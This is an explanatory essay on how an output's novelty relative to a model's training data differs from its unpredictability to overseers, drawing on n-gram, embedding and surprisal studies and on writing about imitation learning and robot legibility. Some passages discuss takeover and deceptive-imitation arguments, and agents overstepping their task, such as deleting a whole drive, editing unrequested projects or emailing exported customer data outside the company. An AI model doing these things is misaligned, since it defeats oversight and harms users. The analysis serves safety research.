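# Novelty relative to the training data and unpredictability to human overseers

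## Two questions about a model's output

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as newer AI agents that browse the web, write software and send messages on a user's behalf. People can ask two questions about a model's output. The first is whether the output is typical of the text the model learned from, rare in it, or missing from it. The second is whether the people in charge of the model would have expected the output. These questions are separate because the people who wrote the text are not the people who supervise the model, though they are easy to confuse because both involve humans. The second question matters because supervisors prepare only for the outputs they foresee.

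### How a model learns from text

The training corpus is the body of text, mostly from the web, on which a language model first learns to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Before training, developers remove duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge, so the corpus is a filtered sample of what people write.

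Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe the training step in full. At each position in a passage from the corpus, the model predicts the next word. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text supplies the answers. Developers repeat this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict its training corpus.

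A base model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "the patient complained of chest", it might give "pain" a probability of 0.9, "tightness" 0.05, and thousands of other words a tiny probability each. To generate text, the software picks a word, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, it always takes the most probable word. At one, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Above one, it flattens the probabilities, so unlikely words come up more often. At any temperature above zero, a model described as producing "typical" text can also produce unlikely text. For example, at temperature one, a continuation with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand runs.

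Few people use a base model as it stands. Developers first train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences among several answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

An overseer is a person who supervises a model by setting its task, approving its actions or reviewing its outputs. Both an engineer who reads an agent's logs and an office manager who tells an agent to fix a billing problem and clicks "approve" when prompted are overseers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as pursuing goals "with much less oversight or assistance from humans" than earlier systems. Any overseer has read only a tiny fraction of the training corpus.

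### Memory and expectation

Researchers who study animal behaviour have faced a similar pair of questions. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, reviewed the formal definitions of both words and complained that their colleagues used them more or less interchangeably. They argue that detecting novelty requires checking memory for whether the animal has met something before, while detecting surprise requires comparing what happened with what the animal predicted. Past experience shapes the prediction, but the comparison doesn't involve searching memory, so a thing can be "unanticipated without being un-experienced".

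Their examples show that a familiar event can still be surprising. If you press the unlock button on your key fob, pull the handle and find the car door locked, you are surprised, even though you have come across locked doors all your life. In a standard laboratory task, participants hear a run of identical tones and then the moo of a cow. Neuroscientists have called the brain's response to the moo a "novelty" response, though every participant had heard a cow before.

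A musical example is closer to the problem with language models. In a piece by Peter Schickele, who wrote comic works under the name P.D.Q. Bach, the orchestra plays a famous Beethoven theme but replaces Beethoven's continuation, which is extremely rare in Western music, with a banal ending. Audiences burst out laughing because they know the symphony and expected the rare continuation. The banal ending is more common in music at large, so a prediction based on statistics for all music would have favored it.

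Surprisal puts a number on the expectation side. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. An outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Because the probabilities of successive words multiply, their surprisals add, so three words in a row with a probability of 1/8 each have a total surprisal of 9 bits. The error that developers reduce when they train a base model is the average surprisal of the actual next words in the corpus.

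Barto and colleagues, who take the word from Tribus, add that surprisal is always conditional on some context or model, whether or not the formula shows it. There is no such thing as the surprisal of a sentence, only its surprisal for a given predictor in a given situation. For the same reason they object to a habit in machine learning of calling an input "novel" whenever its estimated probability is low. An event that happened once, years ago, and was unlike anything else may be very improbable and perfectly familiar. (Measures of corpus novelty inherit the difficulty: a text can be absent from the corpus, or present and improbable.)

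Barto and colleagues think that novel things are often, and perhaps always, surprising, because nobody can predict something they have no representation of. Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, allow for exceptions. They define novelty as unfamiliarity regardless of the situation, and surprise as unexpectedness given a cue. In simple cases, novelty depends on how often the observer has seen the item overall, and surprise depends on how often the item has followed that particular cue. Suppose a display has alternated between a red square and a red circle and then switches to a blue square followed by a blue triangle. The second time the blue pair appears, the triangle is still unfamiliar, but the observer can predict it from the blue square. They also cite an experiment on mice in which a group of neurons responded strongly to new images but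 not to familiar images that broke a predictable pattern, which suggests that novelty detection and surprise detection can be separate in the brain as well as in definition.

All of this work concerns a single creature that has both the memory and the expectation, and that formed the expectation from its own experience. With a language model, novelty is measured against the training corpus, while surprise depends on the expectations of an overseer, which she formed through her own schooling, job and reading. The two measures can disagree in either direction. A model asked to summarise a contract that two firms signed this morning will produce a text that no corpus contains and that surprises nobody. Conversely, an agent clearing space on a server may propose a command that is common in system administrators' logs but unfamiliar to the office manager who has to approve it. A base model trained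 on many such logs might give the command a probability of one in four, or 2 bits, while the manager, if asked beforehand, might have given it one in a thousand, or about 10 bits. These figures are invented, but they show how two predictors with different experience can disagree without either making a mistake.

One complication is that overseers hardly ever predict exact words. They expect kinds of thing. Barto and colleagues report an example from the theorist Palm that shows why this matters: a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 astonishes people, and a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 does not, though the two are equally probable. People file the first under a description that almost no draw fits. An overseer likewise expects "some sort of clean-up command" or "a polite email", and what matters is whether the output falls under a description she had in mind. (Foresight comes in several strengths,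 from naming the very output to merely not ruling out its kind.)

### The argument from imitation

With the terms in place, it is possible to set out the reasoning that treats the two standards as one:

1. A model that learns to imitate human text produces what is typical of human text.
2. What is typical of human text is what human overseers expect.
3. So such a model will not catch its overseers out.

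People seldom state this claim so directly, but similar claims are easy to find. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, argues that if a simulation of a human is faithful, we can have "justified trust" in it when it runs faster than any human could. Trusting the simulation's character is weaker than being able to predict its actions, but the argument relies on the same idea that what is human is known to us.

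The word "human" refers to different groups in the two premises. In premise 1 it means everyone whose writing reached the corpus, which is millions of people with all kinds of trades and hobbies, while in premise 2 it means the two or three people watching a particular model on a particular day. The inference also has a gap, because premise 1 describes outputs in general, but a single output is enough to surprise an overseer. A model that faithfully reproduces human text also reproduces its rare passages, at roughly their natural rate.

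### The best case for the first premise

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most careful defence of something close to premise 1 in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, focusing on the risk of extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would accept everyone's death. An imitation learner that seized control and let humanity die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

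Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments to the contrary, several of which involve a component inside the learner that pursues its own goal and takes control of the output. One argument, from Krueger, is that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner might pick up the simpler rule and seek unlimited power as a result. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data are full of human effort that falls visibly short of the best possible, and that a system clever enough to take over the world would notice the difference. Another argument, drawn from Hubinger and colleagues, is that a component could imitate faithfully during training in order to act differently after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a component can do nothing useful except pass along the work of whichever part does the imitating, and that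 training will tend to replace it with something simpler. They concede that this reply is not conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build the system.

Of the six scenarios, Branwen's is the most relevant here. A model starts treating its own recent text as the opening of a story about a superintelligent machine, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that the human author the model imitates does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would not contain a workable plan.

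The opening argument depends on that reply more than it appears to. No human has taken total control, but none has had the chance, so history does not settle what people would do with that much power. Some would surely use it badly. Our main protection from a good imitation of such a person is that the person lacks the means to take control. That protection may be weaker than it looks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitating the humans in the data from predicting humans in general, and notes that a predictor could produce outputs beyond the ability of any human it has seen, because it might predict that more capable humans will exist under some condition. It still could not exceed every conceivable human. A base model is a predictor in this sense, so its competence is not simply limited to that of the most capable author in the corpus.

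Even so, the case for premise 1 seems fairly strong for a system that only imitates. The same researchers proved a related formal result in an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). They describe an imitator that can query the human demonstrator, and prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its likelihood has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead.

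Cohen and Hutter do not assert premise 2 in either work. Their standard is whether an output could pass for a human's, and the bound in the earlier paper compares the imitator with its demonstrator. Neither depends on what an observer would have expected. Since humans often surprise one another, everything Cohen and Hutter claim could be true of a model that surprised its overseers every day. For example, a flawless imitation of a chess grandmaster would keep playing moves that an amateur watching the game had not considered, and each of those moves would be evidence that the imitation was good.

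### What reward changes

Premise 1 also covers less of current practice than it might appear to. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the defence of imitation, states that all cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model. They do this by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In these models, the typicality of human text thus acts as a restraint on a system that is seeking reward. That restraint may be weakening. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the base model and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

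When an automatic check supplies the reward, a program that passes the tests gets the same reward whether or not any human would have written it that way. Human ratings depend on people, but they measure whether a rater liked an output after reading it, not whether she would have predicted it. Some developers also train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, so part of what the smaller model imitates comes from another machine.

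Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction. They contrast imitation learners with long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to restrict the second group. A frontier model of 2026 has features of both, so premise 1 is only partly true of it. A defender of the argument could limit it to base models, where premise 1 is strongest, but this would not strengthen premise 2, because a base model's overseers have read no more of its corpus than anyone else has.

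## Novelty relative to a training corpus

Corpus novelty is the degree to which an output, or its content, is absent from the training corpus or improbable under it. Researchers measure it by counting the output's word sequences that do not appear in the corpus, estimating how far the output's meaning lies from the nearest passage in the corpus, or checking how improbable the output is under a base model. The same sentence can score very differently on each measure. In the earlier example of a newly signed contract, suppose the two firms are called Osgood and Hartley and the model's summary reads "Osgood shall pay Hartley within thirty days."

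### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. The n-gram novelty of an output is the share of its n-grams, including overlapping ones, that never appear in the corpus. The Osgood sentence has seven words and therefore four 4-grams, running from "Osgood shall pay Hartley" to "Hartley within thirty days". All four contain the name Hartley alongside words that don't usually accompany it. If none of them appears in the corpus, the sentence has a 4-gram novelty of 100%, even though every word in it is common.

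The share of n-grams that are new depends heavily on n. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with letters in place of words. If the corpus consists of "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", then one of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples, and both four-letter sequences. The share can only rise with n, because a sequence that contains something new is itself new. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences of length four to six because, with web-scale corpora, almost no shorter sequence is new and almost every longer one is.

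The share of a model's word sequences that are absent from its training data means little without a human baseline. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests called RAVEN and ran it on four now-outdated models, the largest being GPT-2. They had each model continue the openings of 1,000 documents from outside its training set, then compared the results with the original human text. The human text had 1.4 to 3.3 times as many new bigrams. For the models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of bigrams were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For sequences longer than five words, however, the models produced more new sequences than people did.

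The models also occasionally copied long passages. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced over 1,000 words at a stretch from its training set. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the corpus causes this copying. The Wikipedia collection included 159 articles about different years of the same rowing race, and a 100-word passage that three of the models copied appeared in the collection 56 times.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger models and got the opposite pattern. They tested Pythia, a family of open models, against its training corpus, the Pile, which is about thirty times the size of GPT-2's. They counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Text from the largest Pythia model was more novel than human text over short sequences and less novel over long ones. In the model's text, 8% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in human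 text, and 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference. The cause is hard to establish afterwards, but two choices of method could account for part of it. First, RAVEN let each model pick only from its 40 most likely next words. Merrill and colleagues show that such restrictions lower novelty, enough to bring it below the human level even for short sequences. Second, RAVEN took its human text from the same collection as the training data. Merrill and colleagues first tried such a baseline and found that a quarter of the human documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, presumably because the collection contained duplicates. This made the human writers look less original than they were, so Merrill and colleagues switched to text from after the Pile's cut-off date.

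Sampling settings also affect n-gram novelty a good deal. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of the same Pythia model's ten-token sequences that were new fell from 93% to 71%. An n-gram score therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings.

### Distance in meaning

An n-gram count cannot detect a paraphrase. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) requires a paper's novelty score to fall when someone adds a paraphrase of it to the reference collection, because the collection then contains the paper's content. An n-gram count does not meet this requirement when the paraphrase shares none of the original's word sequences.

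Semantic measures try to compare meanings directly. They rely on an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *LLM Review* (2026) gives the simplest version of the measure:

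semantic novelty = 1 − max cos(u, v)

Here u is the embedding of the output, v is the embedding of a passage in the corpus, and the maximum runs over all passages. If the closest passage has a similarity of 0.9, the output's novelty is 0.1. The Osgood sentence would score low, because any large corpus contains many clauses about one party paying another within thirty days.

Doing this for a whole training corpus takes more machinery. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, did it for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, embedded each one, and retrieved the 100 passages nearest to a given output. A slower and more exact model then rescored those 100 against the output, piece by piece. Finally, they divided the best scores by the scores of human text from outside the corpus, so that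 a ratio below 1 means the output is further from the corpus than the human text is. The passages and the index take up about 20 terabytes. (The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*.)

Text with new wording can still closely follow a passage in the training corpus. In one illustration from Davydov and colleagues, two corpus passages convey the same information as a model's output in different words. As the n-grams get longer, the overlap count no longer detects the match, but the embeddings remain similar. Across their experiments, the researchers conclude that models draw on training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had reported.

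Davydov and colleagues' measure can also misjudge novelty, as it may have done in one of their examples. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model answered that it isn't harmful, which was much closer to the corpus than the reference answer was. A version of the model further trained to follow instructions answered that gum can block the digestive system, and this answer's similarity score was about half that of the reference answer. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct and the warning as more novel. But parents have given children this warning for generations, so a large web corpus probably contains it. The measure could also score a novel answer as familiar. "Take two tablets a day" and "take twenty tablets a day" would probably be close together in most embeddings, despite the large difference in dose. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that their results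 depend on the embedding model they chose.

### Improbability under a base model

The probability measure uses a base model instead of a search through the corpus. A researcher runs the output through the base model and averages the surprisal of its tokens. A high average means the text is unlike what the model learned to predict.

Like any surprisal, the score depends on what comes before the text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they scored very short stories. One model had answered a writing prompt with the single word "Silence". Scored alone, this story came to 6.2 nats per token (about 9 bits), while typical stories from the models in their study averaged around 2 nats. The base model had no indication of what the text was about, and a one-word story has no later words to bring the average down. The researchers fixed this by putting the writing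 prompt before every story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

Likewise, the two names in the Osgood sentence are very improbable without any preceding text, but a base model could predict nearly every word of the sentence if the contract were in the prompt. So the sentence is entirely new by the 4-gram count, old by its meaning, and either new or old by its probability, depending on whether the prompt includes the contract.

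The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Every run of up to five words in "Paris is the capital of Peru" is common, since many pages contain "Paris is the capital of" and many contain "is the capital of Peru". The sentence's embedding is probably close to those of many true sentences about capitals. Only the surprisal of the last word marks the sentence as unusual.

This kind of disagreement appears in experimental results. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the open model OLMo-7B before and after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The further-trained version produced a larger share of new n-grams on all three writing tasks. In poetry, the share of new 5-grams rose from 41% to 71%. Davydov and colleagues likewise found that further-trained versions of SmolLM2 moved away from the corpus in meaning. Yet Nik Khah and Bahreini found that after the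 same kind of training, stories from OLMo-7B's successor, OLMo-2, became 7% to 9% less surprising per token to a base model from another family. For Zephyr, a second model family, the drop was 24% to 25%.

So further training seems to make text more novel by two measures and less novel by the third. The studies used different models and tasks, and the comparison by Padmakumar and colleagues rests on one pair of models, so further study may partly resolve the conflict. But the measures could also really disagree, because a trained model could adopt a consistent style whose exact phrases are uncommon in the corpus but whose next word is easy to predict. Anyone who reports that a model has become "more novel" should therefore say which measure they used.

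### What expert readers make of new wording

Some researchers have used n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested this measure against the judgments of 26 professional writers. The main study used 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories and 50 generated by two OLMo models, whose training data anyone can search. The writers gave 7,542 ratings of short expressions from these passages, judging whether each expression made sense by itself, fitted the passage, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

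The researchers then scored every expression for n-gram novelty. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter by that score did not count as creative, partly because the writers judged only about 7% of all the expressions they rated to be novel. A rise of one standard deviation in the score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, but the score is a poor guide to whether any particular expression is creative.

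Many of the failures were phrases that nobody had written before because they don't work. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that scored high on novelty but did not fit its passage. Higher n-gram novelty was associated with a worse fit to the passage in text from the OLMo models, but not in the human stories. Conversely, about a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average for n-gram novelty. One was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer praised for how bluntly it revealed a character's mind.

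These ratings concern literary merit, and a tactic or a piece of code can be new and important without having any. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a high n-gram score, since rare wording is often a mistake and a writer can express a fresh idea in common words.

### Rare overall and probable in context

Saakyan and colleagues computed their novelty score from a probability that they obtained by counting:

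P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

The context is the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. The formula clearly shows the difference between being rare in the corpus and being improbable in context.

The Latin legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* means that when a statute lists some things, it excludes the others. Suppose a hypothetical corpus of a trillion words contains "alterius" 10,000 times, or once in every 100 million words. A predictor that used only word frequencies would give it a surprisal of about 27 bits. Suppose also that the first four words of the maxim occur together 5,000 times, and "alterius" comes next in 4,950 of those cases. Given those four words, "alterius" has a probability of 0.99 and a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, so it is very easy to predict there even though it is extremely rare in the corpus.

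The same thing happens on a larger scale with whole topics. How often a statement appears in a corpus depends on how often its subject comes up, and on how often people make the statement when it does:

P(subject and statement) = P(subject) × P(statement | subject)

If one document in a million concerns a certain kind of industrial valve, and half of those documents describe the same repair, then the repair appears in one document in two million. But when a model's prompt already describes the valve and its fault, the repair has a probability of about one half. The repair is rare in the corpus but typical in context, meaning probable given the situation.

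This is why a web-scale corpus makes so much specialist content typical in context. OLMo-2's training corpus has 4.2 trillion tokens. A specialty that takes up one millionth of it still has 4.2 million tokens, or roughly thirty books, which is enough to establish what practitioners usually say and do. A small corpus might hold only a few pages on the same specialty, and a model could hardly learn the usual practice from those.

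The counts overstate how well a model learns the rarest material. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia models predict the end of a training n-gram better the more often it occurs in the corpus. If a maxim appears five times, always with the same ending, the counting formula gives that ending a probability of 1, but the model may give it a much lower one. A prompt also doesn't always settle the subject. Given a vague question about a broken machine, the model spreads its probability over many kinds of machine, and the valve repair becomes improbable again.

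### Wording, method and combination

The discussion so far has mostly been about whether a string of words is new. But people who worry about a new output from an AI agent usually mean a new way of doing something, or a new arrangement of familiar steps.

A model's wording can become more novel without its ideas becoming more novel. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) presents a sampler that favours words far in meaning from the recent text whenever a base model is undecided about how to continue. The sampler roughly doubled 4-gram novelty against the OLMo-2 corpus and cut word-for-word blocks of training text to about a quarter. The ideas showed no detectable difference from those produced by ordinary sampling, but a language model judged that comparison and could have missed a small difference.

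To measure novelty of method, researchers need to compare what outputs do. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which tests AI agents on machine-learning engineering, embeds an agent's written plan and the code it finally ran as one text, then computes the distance to the most similar earlier attempt. Because the comparison is with earlier attempts rather than a training corpus, a standard textbook technique would count as new if no earlier attempt had used it. This is a sensible way to track whether agents keep exploring, but it does not show whether a technique is new to the world. Some mistaken claims of discovery come from confusing the two.

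A work has novelty of combination when every part is in the corpus but the whole is not. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* includes a rule for how a paper's novelty score should change when all of its claims are added to the reference collection. If one added paper contains all the claims, the original is close to a duplicate and its score should fall a long way. If each claim is in a different added paper, the score should fall less, because there is still some novelty in bringing the claims together.

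New combinations of familiar steps are easy to produce. A trade with 1,000 standard steps has more than 41 billion possible sets of four. Most are missing from any corpus, generally because they would be pointless, but a few would serve a purpose. For example, an agent might export a table of customers, compress the file and email it to an outside address. Each step appears in many tutorials, so the agent's n-grams could all be old and each step typical in context, whether or not anyone had ever described the full sequence. Of the measures above, only one that compares whole plans has much chance of showing whether the sequence is new.

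### When nobody outside can search the corpus

Nearly all of these results come from models with public training data, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. The companies behind the most widely used models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a given output appears in it and can only search similar data.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, used a 10-terabyte sample of the public web, collected up to March 2022, as a substitute for the models' training data. They gave ordinary writing tasks to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini and looked for strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the sample. Such strings made up 7% to 15% of the models' text, depending on the model. For most of the human writing they compared, the median was zero.

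Aerni and colleagues describe their matches as a lower bound, since the companies may also have used newer pages and private sources. The bound is slightly less firm than this implies, because developers filter what they collect and may have excluded some of the matching web pages. A 50-character string can also be a stock phrase that a model would produce without having memorized it. One comparison suggests that memorization does contribute to the overlap. When the researchers asked for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the models' cut-off dates as for later ones.

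Using a substitute corpus can change the direction of a result. Padmakumar and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a large reference collection of internet text, found that training on human preferences made models' text less original by n-grams. When they searched the actual training data, they found that further training made the text more original. They suggest that the choice of corpus could explain the discrepancy.

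For a closed model, a claim of corpus novelty is an estimate, and it is easier to refute than to confirm. A match in a public source shows that the content existed before the model produced it, which is usually enough to refute a claim that the model invented it. A failed search shows only that the content, in the form searched for, was missing from the sources searched. The probability measure has a similar limit, because an outsider must use another base model as the predictor, and that model was trained on a different corpus.

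## What it means for overseers to foresee an output

A researcher can measure corpus novelty by searching the corpus or running a base model. Nobody keeps a similar record of what an overseer expects, so the researcher has to ask her. Her answer depends heavily on whether the question is about predicting an output or understanding it, because she may understand at a glance an output she couldn't name in advance, or correctly predict one she then can't read.

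### Listing, recognising and judging

An output is foreseeable to a specific overseer if she would have listed it, or its kind, as a real possibility if asked beforehand. It is recognisable if she would see what it does, and whether it is harmful, when shown it. Recognising an output therefore requires both understanding it and judging whether it is harmful, and people can be able to do one without the other.

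Take the earlier example of the office manager whose agent is clearing space on a server. She predicts that it will delete old log files, and it then asks her to approve this command:

`find /var/log -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -delete`

The command deletes compressed log files that nothing has changed for more than 30 days. This is what she predicted, but she can't read the command, so she doesn't know that. An engineer at the same company can read it easily and knows exactly which files will go. He doesn't know that a court has ordered the company to keep them, so he understands the command and misjudges the harm. (Some harms are visible only to people with specialist training.)

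People can also recognise things they would never have listed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the AI agents they use. One recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. Few people would have put that on a list, but anyone who knows what a C drive is can see the problem. Another interviewee rejects every command that contains "sudo", which runs a command with an administrator's powers. A rule like this blocks some harmful commands that the overseer doesn't understand, but it also blocks harmless ones.

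Recognition might be enough if an overseer saw every action before it took effect, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. An overseer then has to rely partly on decisions she made earlier, such as which folders the agent may open and which actions require her approval. About half of the practitioners who answered a follow-up survey by Salerno and colleagues said they set such limits in advance. These limits depend on foresight, because an overseer will restrict only what she has thought of.

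### The action, its kind and its result

The manager could have foreseen the exact command, the kind of action (deleting old logs) or the result (more free space). Overseers mostly expect kinds of output rather than exact outputs. They can do little else with agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions.

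To be useful, a prediction must specify a narrow enough kind of output. "The agent will run a command" is useless because it covers nearly everything an agent does on a server. One reasonable rule is that a kind is narrow enough if the overseer would take the same precautions against everything in it. "The agent will delete files" is too broad by this rule, because it covers both old logs and the customer database, and she would guard the database far more carefully.

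Someone can foresee an action without foreseeing its result. The manager might correctly predict that the agent will restart the server, without realising that the restart will erase a colleague's unsaved work. It is also common to foresee the result but not the action, and in some settings the result is much easier to predict.

### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called this second situation Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a mind far more intelligent than a human's, an editor rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write such a story.

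*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the concept using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's exact moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play at that level, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

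The argument rules out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. A club player can guess many of a champion's moves, such as obvious recaptures. An overseer could similarly foresee most of what a more capable system does and still miss the few actions that matter most.

The entry then compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%, and any move it makes has a surprisal of about 4.3 bits. RandomBlue picks each move at random using your probabilities. So you assign the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

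An unlikely move also means something different in each case. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought improbable, it has probably seen something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So to tell how worried to be about an action, an overseer needs some idea of how the system chose it as well as its surprisal.

Results are harder to predict outside chess. Everyone knows Deep Blue's goal, and "win, lose or draw" covers everything about the result that matters to the players. No such list covers everything that matters about the result of an office task. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. Someone who predicted that the agent would make the requested change could have been right and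 still have missed the changes to the other projects, which were the important part of the result.

### Strategies outside the overseer's view

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all the strategies open to it in their minds. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats superior intelligence as the classic cause. Very simple domains are an exception. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. This exception holds only if the system's options are limited to the board. A system that could get a message out and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have a strategy that no analysis of tic-tac-toe includes.

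In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they couldn't recognise its strategy as successful even if they saw it in advance. The entry's example is someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water over surfaces in the house, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the physics needed to see why it works. In the terms used here, ordinary uncontainability means that some of the agent's strategies are not foreseeable, and the strong form means that some are not recognisable either.

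The example requires a difference in knowledge but not in intelligence, since people in the 11th century had much the same brains as we do. An unremarkable system with one relevant fact that its overseer lacks could therefore produce a strategy the overseer wouldn't understand, even if a specialist colleague would.

Arbital also points out that a system can be less capable than a human overall and still be unpredictable, which matters a great deal for present-day systems. This happens when the system searches a part of the problem that people find difficult. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms surprising people are of this type.

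For example, a simple program might build a school timetable by trying millions of random swaps. The head teacher tells it to avoid clashes between classes, and it moves the classes that are hard to schedule to three in the morning. The program has no built-in knowledge of schools, and the head teacher didn't think to forbid night classes because no human planner would have considered them. She could not have foreseen this timetable, but she would recognise the problem as soon as she saw it.

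AI systems can therefore surprise their overseers before they outperform people, and, unlike a surprising move by Deep Blue, a surprising action by one of these systems shouldn't be taken as evidence of a brilliant plan. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. If they are right, an overseer can't predict where a system will surprise her from its average ability.

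### Expectation given a known goal

People who work beside a robot arm need to know where it will move next, so roboticists have defined predictability more precisely. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated it from legibility. As Dragan (2015) later put it, predictable motion "matches the observer's expectation, given the robot's goal". Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it from the motion. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses both as probabilities, which in simplified form are:

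predictability = P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far, observer's model of the robot)

legibility = P(true goal | behaviour so far)

Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches for the one on the right. If you know which cup it is reaching for, you expect its hand to take a direct path. If you don't know, you can't tell from a direct path until the hand is close. The robot could make its goal clear sooner by swinging its hand out to the right, but that motion is less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making a motion predictable can conflict with making its goal clear.

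*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents an algorithm that makes a robot depart from the expected path to show its intent. Novice users found the motion more legible when the departure stayed within a certain limit. Beyond that limit, they found it confusing and were less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. So an action that an observer didn't foresee can sometimes be easier to understand than the one she expected, provided it isn't too strange.

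Predictability can also change with experience. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa had people watch a robot move and then tested how well they could predict its movements. Watching improved their predictions significantly, though how much depended on how natural the motion was. An overseer who has worked with an agent for a month may likewise foresee outputs that a new overseer would not.

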